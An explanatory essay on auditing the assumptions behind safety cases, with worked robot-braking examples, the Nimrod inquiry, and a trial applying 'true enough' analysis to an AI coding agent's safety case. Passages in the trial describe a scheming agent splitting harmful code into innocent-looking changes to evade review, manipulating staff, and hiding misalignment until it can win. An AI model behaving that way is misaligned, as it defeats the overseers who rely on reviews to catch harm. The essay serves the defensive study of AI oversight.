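An engineer who has found a negligibility assumption can compare the factor's largest possible effect with the safety margin. If nobody knows how large the factor can be, the engineer can increase it in the calculation until it uses up the margin, and then ask whether it could ever become that large. For the robot's sensor, a delay of 80 milliseconds uses up the margin. The manufacturer may be able to rule out a delay that long even if it can't state the exact delay in every condition.

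Engineers also need to vary the factors together. Suppose the robot must stop within 0.5 m, and the basic calculation gives 0.34 m. Three things could be slightly worse than the calculation assumes:

| Change | Stopping distance |
|---|---|
| Speed of 2.2 m/s instead of 2 m/s | 0.41 m |
| Friction of 0.5 instead of 0.6 | 0.41 m |
| Sensor delay of 50 milliseconds instead of none | 0.44 m |
| All three changes | 0.60 m |

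Each change alone leaves the robot within its limit, but together they put it 10 cm over. Adding the three separate increases would predict only 0.58 m, but the true figure is higher because the changes reinforce one another. For instance, a faster robot travels further during the same delay.

With three factors and two values for each, there are 2³ = 8 combinations to calculate. With 20 factors there are more than a million, so engineers usually try a random sample or concentrate on the factors that matter most. Trying only the extreme values is enough for the robot, since more speed, more delay or less friction always makes the stop longer. But this method can miss the worst case when it lies in the middle of the range, as when a machine shakes most at a speed between its slowest and fastest.

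Another test is de-idealisation, which means putting a neglected factor back into the model to see whether the result changes. Robert Hall did this when he dropped the assumption of perfect competition from Solow's measure of productivity growth.

Hindriks recounts how the economist Werner Roeger used the same approach to explain a different puzzle about this measure. Economists can calculate Solow's measure from either the quantities or the prices of inputs and output. The two results should agree if Solow's assumptions are true, but for the United States they didn't. Roeger explained over 90% of the difference by assuming that firms could charge more than marginal cost.

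Engineers can look for similar disagreements, because comparing two calculations that ought to match may reveal a false assumption that neither would reveal alone. If a robot slows at a steady rate, its braking distance is half its initial speed multiplied by its stopping time. Suppose a stopwatch shows that it takes half a second to stop from 2 m/s. The distance must then be about 0.5 m, but the friction formula gives 0.34 m. Something in the description of the floor or the brakes is wrong, though the disagreement doesn't show what.

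### Replacing one false assumption with others

Idealising assumptions can't always be replaced with realistic ones. The biologist Richard Levins pointed out in 1966 that a model of an animal population without simplifications might need 100 simultaneous equations, which nobody could solve or interpret. Some of the true values are also unknown. Fuller (2025), in *Tractability assumptions and derivational robustness, a matchmade in heaven?*, describes Levins's alternative, robustness analysis. The modeller builds several models that share the realistic assumptions but make different false ones. If all the models give a similar result, that result probably doesn't depend on any particular false assumption.

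For example, the formula for the robot's stopping distance assumes that the brakes reach full force instantly. Suppose they really take 50 milliseconds, but nobody knows how the force builds up. An engineer could try three possibilities:

- If the force rises steadily, the robot brakes in 0.39 m.
- If the brakes work at half force for 50 milliseconds and then at full force, the distance is again 0.39 m.
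- If there is no force at all for 50 milliseconds and then full force, the distance is 0.44 m.

With another 0.04 m for the sensor's delay, all three distances are within the limit of 0.5 m. Having no brakes for the full 50 milliseconds is the worst case for any build-up that reaches full force within that time, so 0.44 m is an upper bound for all such build-ups. When a bound like this is available, it is stronger evidence than agreement among a few models.

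The choice between de-idealisation and robustness analysis depends on what people know about the assumption. Fuller follows the philosopher James Woodward in contrasting two cases. Changing the exponent in Newton's law of gravity makes its predictions for the planets fail, but this is no objection to the law, because strong independent evidence supports Newton's exponent. Some economic models of how much people care about others' welfare also work only with particular values. Results that depend on those values are suspect, because the evidence doesn't favour them over others and the values probably differ between people.

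A modeller should use the best value if it is known, and try all the candidates if several are equally plausible. Fuller uses this rule to criticise philosophers who treat robustness analysis as the natural test for tractability assumptions. Newton ignored the planets' pull on one another because he lacked the mathematics to include it, but a more accurate assumption was always available. The reason for making an assumption therefore doesn't determine how to test it.

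The main criticism of robustness analysis, which Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober made in 1993, is that models can agree because of something they have in common, such as a shared mistake, rather than because of a fact about the world. For example, the three braking models all assume a friction coefficient of 0.6, and with the sensor's delay included they agree on a distance between 0.43 and 0.48 m. On the wet floor the robot needs more than a metre. A fourth model with a different build-up of braking force would agree with the other three and contain the same error.

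Robustness analysis tests only the assumptions that differ between the models. A reviewer who is told that several models agree should therefore ask for a list of the assumptions they share, since the agreement is no evidence for those. The same applies when a developer asks several AI models to judge whether a transcript shows harmful behaviour, because models that learned from similar data may all overlook the same thing.

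### Why tests inside the assumed domain can't reveal a wrong one

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that part of the warehouse floor is wet. The developer runs 1,000 braking tests on a dry track, and the robot passes them all. Bayes' rule shows how these results should change the reviewer's opinion:

*P*(wet | passes) / *P*(dry | passes) = [*P*(wet) / *P*(dry)] × [*P*(passes | wet) / *P*(passes | dry)].

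Here "wet" and "dry" describe the warehouse, and "passes" describes the results on the track. The state of the warehouse has no effect on those results, so the last fraction is 1. The reviewer should still think there is a 10% chance that the warehouse floor is wet, even after a million tests. The tests are good evidence about how the robot brakes on dry floors, but only an observation that depends on the state of the warehouse can be evidence about whether its floor is dry.

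### Comparing the assumed domain with real use

Makers of automated vehicles have to state the conditions in which their systems can drive, known as the operational design domain. These can include types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. Suppose a company designs a system for motorways with a central barrier, in daylight, at up to 130 km/h and in rain of up to 2.5 mm an hour. To test the domain assumption, the company has to find out whether its customers' journeys stay within those conditions.

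The company can start by comparing its tests with records of real journeys. If 2% of the test distance was in low sun but customers drive 9% of their distance in it, the company needs more such tests. The comparison covers only what the records include, so a log with columns for rain, speed and daylight won't show that a motorway has roadworks with temporary lane markings. The company therefore also has to read reports that don't fit its categories, such as near misses, complaints, and occasions when a driver took over for no recorded reason.

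A random sample of real use can reveal conditions that nobody has listed. If an unlisted condition affects a share *q* of journeys, the chance that a sample of *n* journeys includes at least one is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If the condition affects 1% of journeys, a sample of 300 gives a 95% chance. If it affects one journey in 10,000, the same chance requires about 30,000 journeys. The sample has to cover all seasons and places, because 300 journeys in July won't include any ice. Someone also has to examine each journey closely enough to recognise the condition.

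The next task is to test at the edge of the domain and beyond it. Tests in rain of 2.5 mm an hour show whether the system works at its stated limit, and tests at 3, 5 and 10 mm an hour show what happens beyond it. The robot's stopping distance increases gradually as friction falls. It stops in 0.49 m at the friction limit of 0.45, and in 0.55 m at 0.40, which is 5 cm too far. A robot that releases its brakes when its wheels lock would fail much more suddenly. An operator who knows that a system fails suddenly can set the limit further from the point of failure.

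Conditions also need testing in combination. A vehicle may cope with its top speed on a dry road and with the heaviest permitted rain at 80 km/h, but not with its top speed in that rain. If the stated domain allows this combination, the company has to test it or remove it from the domain.

Even a well-tested domain description can stop matching reality after approval, so someone has to monitor its conditions while the system operates. Each condition needs a measurement, a threshold and a response. The measurement is often another substitute for the condition itself. For example, a car may have to rely on its wiper sensor because it can't measure rain in millimetres an hour. Spray from a lorry might trigger the sensor when it isn't raining, and the sensor might miss a road that is still flooded after the rain has stopped.

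The response also takes time. Some automated systems ask a human driver to take over when conditions change, while more advanced ones have to bring the car to a safe stop themselves. If the driver gets ten seconds to take over, a car at 130 km/h travels about 360 m in that time. A car that can detect fog only once it is in the fog has to drive that distance safely outside its stated domain. The safety argument must therefore cover ten seconds of driving in fog, even though the company never intended the system to do so.

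Adler and Klaes explain that, under European machinery rules, designers should first try to remove a hazard, then add a mechanism that protects people from it, and only then rely on warnings and instructions. For the wet floor, repairing the roof is better than making the robot detect slipping and slow down, which is better than putting up a sign telling staff to keep the robot off wet areas.

The same steps could apply to an AI model. Its developer can specify which tools the model may use, what kinds of work customers give it, and how much prompting techniques can improve before the tests are out of date. The developer has unusually good records for some of these conditions, because every request may pass through its own servers. But it is harder to say where the boundary lies, because there is no agreed measure of how far a request is from the ones in the tests, comparable to the coefficient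 of friction for a floor.

### A decision procedure

The order of the tests matters, because the margin and the sensitivity in a negligibility test both depend on the domain. A reviewer can proceed as follows:

1. Write the assumption next to the conclusion it supports.
2. Ask its author whether it is supposed to be true where people will use the system, or false but harmless. If the only reason for it is that the calculation needed it, treat it as unsupported until someone restates it as one of these claims.
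3. Test the assumptions that are supposed to be true. Give each one a threshold, check it at the place of use, test the system at and beyond the threshold, and choose a way to monitor it and a response if it fails.
4. If one of them is already false, restrict the use or make a new argument for the wider domain.
5. Test the assumptions that are supposed to be harmless, under all the conditions that the domain now includes. Their combined effect has to fit within the margin.
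6. Repeat the procedure when the system, its use, its surroundings or the acceptable limit changes.

The robot's developer says that the floor really is dry, so the reviewer begins with that assumption. The threshold is a friction coefficient of 0.45. A technician measures the floor in several places and at different times of day, and finds a coefficient of 0.2 near the cold store every morning, so the assumption is false. The operator needs the robots in that aisle, so the developer makes a new argument for floors with a coefficient of at least 0.2 and lowers the speed limit to 1.3 m/s. The robots will also compare how far their wheels turn with how far they actually move, and will stop and call for help if they slip more than the new argument allows.

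The developer accepts that the sensor's delay is real but says it is harmless. On the dry floor at the old speed, a delay of up to 80 milliseconds was acceptable. On the wet floor at the new speed, the robot needs 0.43 m to brake, which leaves 0.07 m, so the longest acceptable delay is about 53 milliseconds. The actual delay of 20 milliseconds is within that limit. But if the reviewer had tested the delay first and recorded 80 milliseconds as the limit, someone might later have fitted a cheaper sensor with a delay of 60 milliseconds. The robot would then need 0.51 m to stop near the cold store.

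## How should idealising assumptions be audited?

Developers who test their own assumptions can overlook errors in the ones they most want to believe, so someone else needs to check them. An auditor can check whether the developer followed a process and produced the required documents, or whether the assumptions are true. Checking documents is easier but gives little protection if they are wrong.

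### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod surveillance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had already drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes findings that the work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000.

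Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was full of errors and missed the main dangers. His summary, reposted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that careful work on the safety case would have revealed the fire risks from a duct and from the in-flight refuelling modification, and would have prevented the accident. He thought the whole process was undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

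The safety case was supposed to establish that the aircraft was safe, so assuming this made the argument circular. The assumption also gave people little reason to search for dangers. A 30-year record is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the chance of a fatal fire were the same every year, 30 years without one would show with 95% confidence only that the chance was below about 9.5% a year, because 0.905³⁰ is about 0.05. The chance probably varied, since the aircraft were ageing and engineers had modified them.

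In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed the faults of the military's safety cases, including "prior assumptions of safety", too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, and "audits of process only". An auditor who checks only process can confirm that a team held its meetings, completed its hazard sheets and hired an adviser, but to find the Nimrod's fire risk, somebody had to ask where fuel could leak and what it could touch.

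### Do safety cases encourage false confidence?

Nancy Leveson, who developed the STPA method of hazard analysis, argued in 2011 that writing safety cases encourages confirmation bias. People whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. Leveson would rather have engineers look for ways the system could cause harm.

Sujan et al. (2016) also cite Leveson and the legal scholar Rena Steinzor on the lack of evidence that safety cases help regulators. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* uses the Nimrod as an example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it so.

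Defenders of safety cases can reply that the Nimrod's was a bad one. Haddon-Cave's findings support this, since he believed a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. He recommended reforming safety cases and renaming them "Risk Cases", which would at least prompt their authors to start with a different question. But if defenders dismiss every safety case that fails as a bad one, nobody can test their claim that good ones work.

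A stronger reply is to make the search for contrary evidence part of the method. In Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed, the people writing a safety case argue for its conclusion, look for defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument), and state the doubts that remain. An auditor can see which defeaters the writers raised and how they answered them. This helps only if the writers search hard, and they may be as biased in choosing objections as in choosing evidence.

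### A trial of "true enough"

In their 2026 paper on decision-makers' understanding, Barrett and colleagues tried out an addition to Assurance 2.0 in which they searched a safety case for simplifications and judged whether each was true enough for the decision. They drew on Catherine Elgin's account of felicitous falsehoods. For Barrett and colleagues, a simplification qualifies only if its inaccuracy exposes a structure that people might otherwise miss. "The warehouse robot's sensor responds instantly" would probably qualify, because it simplifies the formula for stopping distance to *v*²/(2*μg*), which makes it easy to see that doubling the speed quadruples the distance. A simplification that didn't qualify could still be a useful assumption, or it could become a defeater.

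Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy ran the trial over 12 weeks, with support from a team leader and from Bloomfield. They invented a company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. Team members played either the experts who prepare the safety case or the manager who makes the decision.

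The team started from DeepMind's published argument that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, and asked whether RobotCorp could use it as a supplier's safety case. They identified four candidates for felicitous falsehoods:

| Candidate | Verdict |
|---|---|
| An AI agent's stealth is equivalent to a human's | Defeater: too little evidence |
| Situational awareness consists of knowing relevant facts, being able to use them, and seeking new ones | Defeater: no evidence that the list is complete |
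| A model that lacks either stealth or situational awareness can't cause unacceptable harm | Defeater: some harm requires no stealth |
| Human oversight works as well on AI agents as on employees | Superseded: the team replaced it |

None of the four assumptions qualified as true enough. The one about oversight is the most instructive, because the team withdrew it without showing that it was false. They objected that it contained no quantity, so no measurement could count for or against it. They replaced it with the claim that RobotCorp's checks would catch at least a share *E* of the harmful changes a specified adversary might try to add to the code. This adversary writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, knows the whole review process, and can split one harmful change into many innocent-looking ones, but it can't alter the checking tools.

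RobotCorp could test the new claim by planting harmful changes and counting how many its checks catch. The team didn't set a value for *E*. To be 95% confident that the checks catch at least 99% of such changes, RobotCorp would need them to catch all of about 300 planted changes, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05.

The replacement removed four of the ten recorded doubts about oversight. Those four were all about whether a human reviewer can outwit the agent. But the new claim depends on the checks not sharing a weakness. The team rated the doubt that they might share one as serious and left it open. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, separately written programs failed on the same inputs, which is a reason to take the doubt seriously.

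The search also changed what the manager had to decide. The team had no evidence yet that the new controls would work, so the manager would now decide whether to pay for developing them, and later whether to use the agent. They also limited the agent to RobotCorp's product development team.

The team also compared the safety case with British government guidance on employees who betray their employers, and found that the case left out an agent that manipulates staff or helps an outside attacker gain access. The team could not have found these routes to harm by examining only what was already written in the case.

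### How much the trial can show

The safety case is for a fictional company, RobotCorp, and lists the evidence for its new controls as "to be gathered". It set a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of unacceptable harm over three months, but the team acknowledged that nobody had derived this number from anything.

The researchers were also testing their own method and had no comparison group, so they showed that people can carry out the search, but not that it finds more problems than an ordinary review. Barrett had led the earlier external review of DeepMind's case, and that review questioned both the comparison with human employees and the claim that harm requires both abilities. So at least two of the three defeaters were not new. The team asked whether their own safety case was coherent only because they had suppressed awkward facts. They reported no such problem, but confirmation bias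 could have led them to the same answer.

A second scenario produced the opposite result. The team considered the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that building superintelligent AI with current techniques would lead to human extinction. This time they accepted all four candidates as felicitous falsehoods, one of them with a possible defeater:

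- AI capability grows with computing power and data. The team accepted this for the past but questioned whether it would continue.
- Nobody can inspect or list all the goals that a model has learned.
- AI systems trained by reinforcement learning seek power.
- A powerful misaligned AI hides its misalignment until it is confident of winning.

The team seems to have applied a looser standard here. The second statement may be literally true, in which case it is not a falsehood. The third and fourth are contested predictions, and someone who uses them to argue for halting AI development presumably believes them. Calling them felicitous falsehoods obscures the difference between a harmless simplification and a claim that still needs evidence.

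The researchers also designed tests of whether the manager making the decision understands the safety case. In one, an expert changes part of the case, and the manager has to predict the consequence in writing before seeing the answer. In another, the manager has to find an error that an expert has planted. The manager also records what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. For example, they may not need to know how a test works if only its result matters. But if the decision depends on an assumption they only partly understand, they have to resolve the gap, justify relying on someone who does understand it, or not make the decision.

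Writing these tests made team members admit gaps in their own understanding, but the team didn't run the tests. Nobody knows yet whether managers who pass them would make better decisions. The researchers also left open what would justify a chief executive in relying on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers.

### Why "true enough" is not a sufficient verdict

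If an auditor decides that an assumption isn't true enough, what the developer should do depends on whether they meant it as a negligibility assumption or a domain assumption.

A developer might claim that human oversight works as well on AI agents as on employees. The developer may mean that agents differ from employees, but that the differences hardly affect how many harmful changes reviewers catch. This is a negligibility assumption, and planting harmful changes would test it. Or the developer may mean that the agent works under the conditions the company designed its reviews for. This is a domain assumption, and it is false if the agent produces more code than the reviewers can read. The developer would then have to limit the agent's output or make a new argument for the larger volume.

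A search for felicitous falsehoods may also miss a wrong description of the domain. An engineer who believes that the warehouse floor is dry won't list this as a deliberate inaccuracy. The trial partly avoided this problem because the team examined substitutions and side-claims even when DeepMind's researchers might have believed them. An auditor should likewise include statements that everyone involved believes.

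Elgin's idea does add a question that the distinction between negligibility and domain leaves out, which is whether a simplification helps people understand the system. This matters because managers can't challenge an argument they can't follow. But an easily understood comparison can mislead. DeepMind's comparison between a scheming model and a dishonest employee is so easy to grasp that readers may not ask how the two differ. A simplification should therefore have a bound or stated conditions before anyone credits it as helpful.

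### What developers and the law require now

Developers' published policies state few of the assumptions behind their safety arguments. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, scored twelve companies. One criterion was whether a company stated the assumptions behind its methods for showing that a model won't cause harm by itself. To get full marks, a company also had to test those assumptions and report how confident it was in them.

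| Score for stating assumptions | Companies |
|---|---|
| 50% | Google DeepMind |
| 25% | Meta |
| 10% | Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| 0% | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

The scores measure what companies had published, and a company may keep better records internally. Some of the policies have also changed since. SaferAI assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. By SaferAI's published weights, the criterion on assumptions accounts for 0.75% of the total score, so a company could do well overall without stating any assumptions.

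Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero for involving internal auditors, and none promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Auditors need access as well as independence. After its cyber tests went wrong, Anthropic discussed giving METR every transcript. An auditor with all the transcripts can look for signs of an internet connection, while one who sees only the test procedure has to take the developer's word that there was none.

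Companies can also weaken the promise to reconsider an argument. Under an earlier version of Google DeepMind's policy, the company would update its safety cases through red-teaming and revised threat models. In the next version, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". SaferAI's researchers note that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weaker commitment without a record of changes and the reasons for them.

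The law mostly relies on these policies. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to submit a policy to the EU's AI Office. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a policy that also covers models they use internally. It sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own policy, but it is unclear what counts as one.

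Fines of this sort may discourage companies from stating assumptions precisely. A company that promises to check every test environment for internet access before each run could face a fine for skipping a check, while one that doesn't mention internet access has no such promise to break. A regulator could reduce this incentive by treating a missing assumption as a fault in itself.

Standards in other industries already require suppliers to state the conditions on which their safety claims depend. Barrett and colleagues give three examples:

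- IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems, requires a safety manual for each compliant component.
- ISO 26262, for road vehicles, requires "assumptions of use" for parts that a supplier designs without knowing which vehicle they will go into.
- EN 50129, for railways, requires "safety application conditions".

They recommend that AI developers give their customers similar documents. DeepMind's argument depended on oversight inside Google, which a customer who buys the model doesn't get.

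ISO 26262 and UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, also impose obligations when someone modifies a system. RobotCorp's safety case similarly limits its claim about the coding agent to a particular model version, supporting software and set of permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may suggest code but can't add it to the product until the team has repeated its tests.

### An assumption register

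Developers can record all their assumptions in a register, with six entries for each. The examples below come from the warehouse with the wet floor and reduced speed limit, and from tests of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

| Entry | Sensor | Floor | Cyber tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The sensor responds instantly | Every robot route has enough friction | The test computers are cut off from the internet |
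| Kind | Negligibility | Domain | Domain |
| Bound or conditions | Delay of at most 53 milliseconds at 1.3 m/s | Friction coefficient of at least 0.2 at all hours | No route from any test computer to an outside address |
| Evidence | Measured delay of 20 milliseconds | Readings on every route at different times of day | Attempts to connect from inside each environment before the first run |
| Owner | Braking engineer | Warehouse manager | A named employee of the developer |
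| Reopened by | A new sensor, a higher speed limit or less friction | A slip alarm, a new route or a new floor surface | A change of supplier or settings, or an outside address in the logs |

The assumption's wording should appear next to the conclusion it supports. By recording the kind of assumption, developers commit to a meaning before anyone criticises the assumption. If they later change "negligibility" to "domain", the register should show the change and the part of the conclusion they withdrew. RobotCorp's team kept the discarded assumption about oversight in the safety case, marked as withdrawn, so that later readers could see what the team used to claim.

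The evidence for an assumption must be dated and come from the setting where people use the system. The assumption's owner must be able to check it and stop the work if it fails. In Anthropic's cyber tests, a named owner with a duty to try the connection could have discovered the internet access before the first run. The event that triggers a review of the assumption must be one that a person or instrument can observe. Reviewing it "when necessary" is not enough, because someone would first have to suspect that the assumption had failed.

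A register can become a document that nobody uses, as the Nimrod's safety case did. The auditor should therefore directly check the entries that the conclusion depends on most, for instance by measuring the friction near the cold store or trying to reach an outside website from a test computer.

The auditor also has to look for assumptions that aren't in the register. One way is to ask two people to examine the system separately and list the assumptions they find. Suppose one lists 40 and the other 30, with 20 on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's assumptions, so if the two worked independently, the second person probably found about half of all the assumptions, which puts the total at about 60. The two lists together contain 50, so about 10 are missing. The number missing is probably higher, because two people with similar training tend to notice and miss the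 same things.
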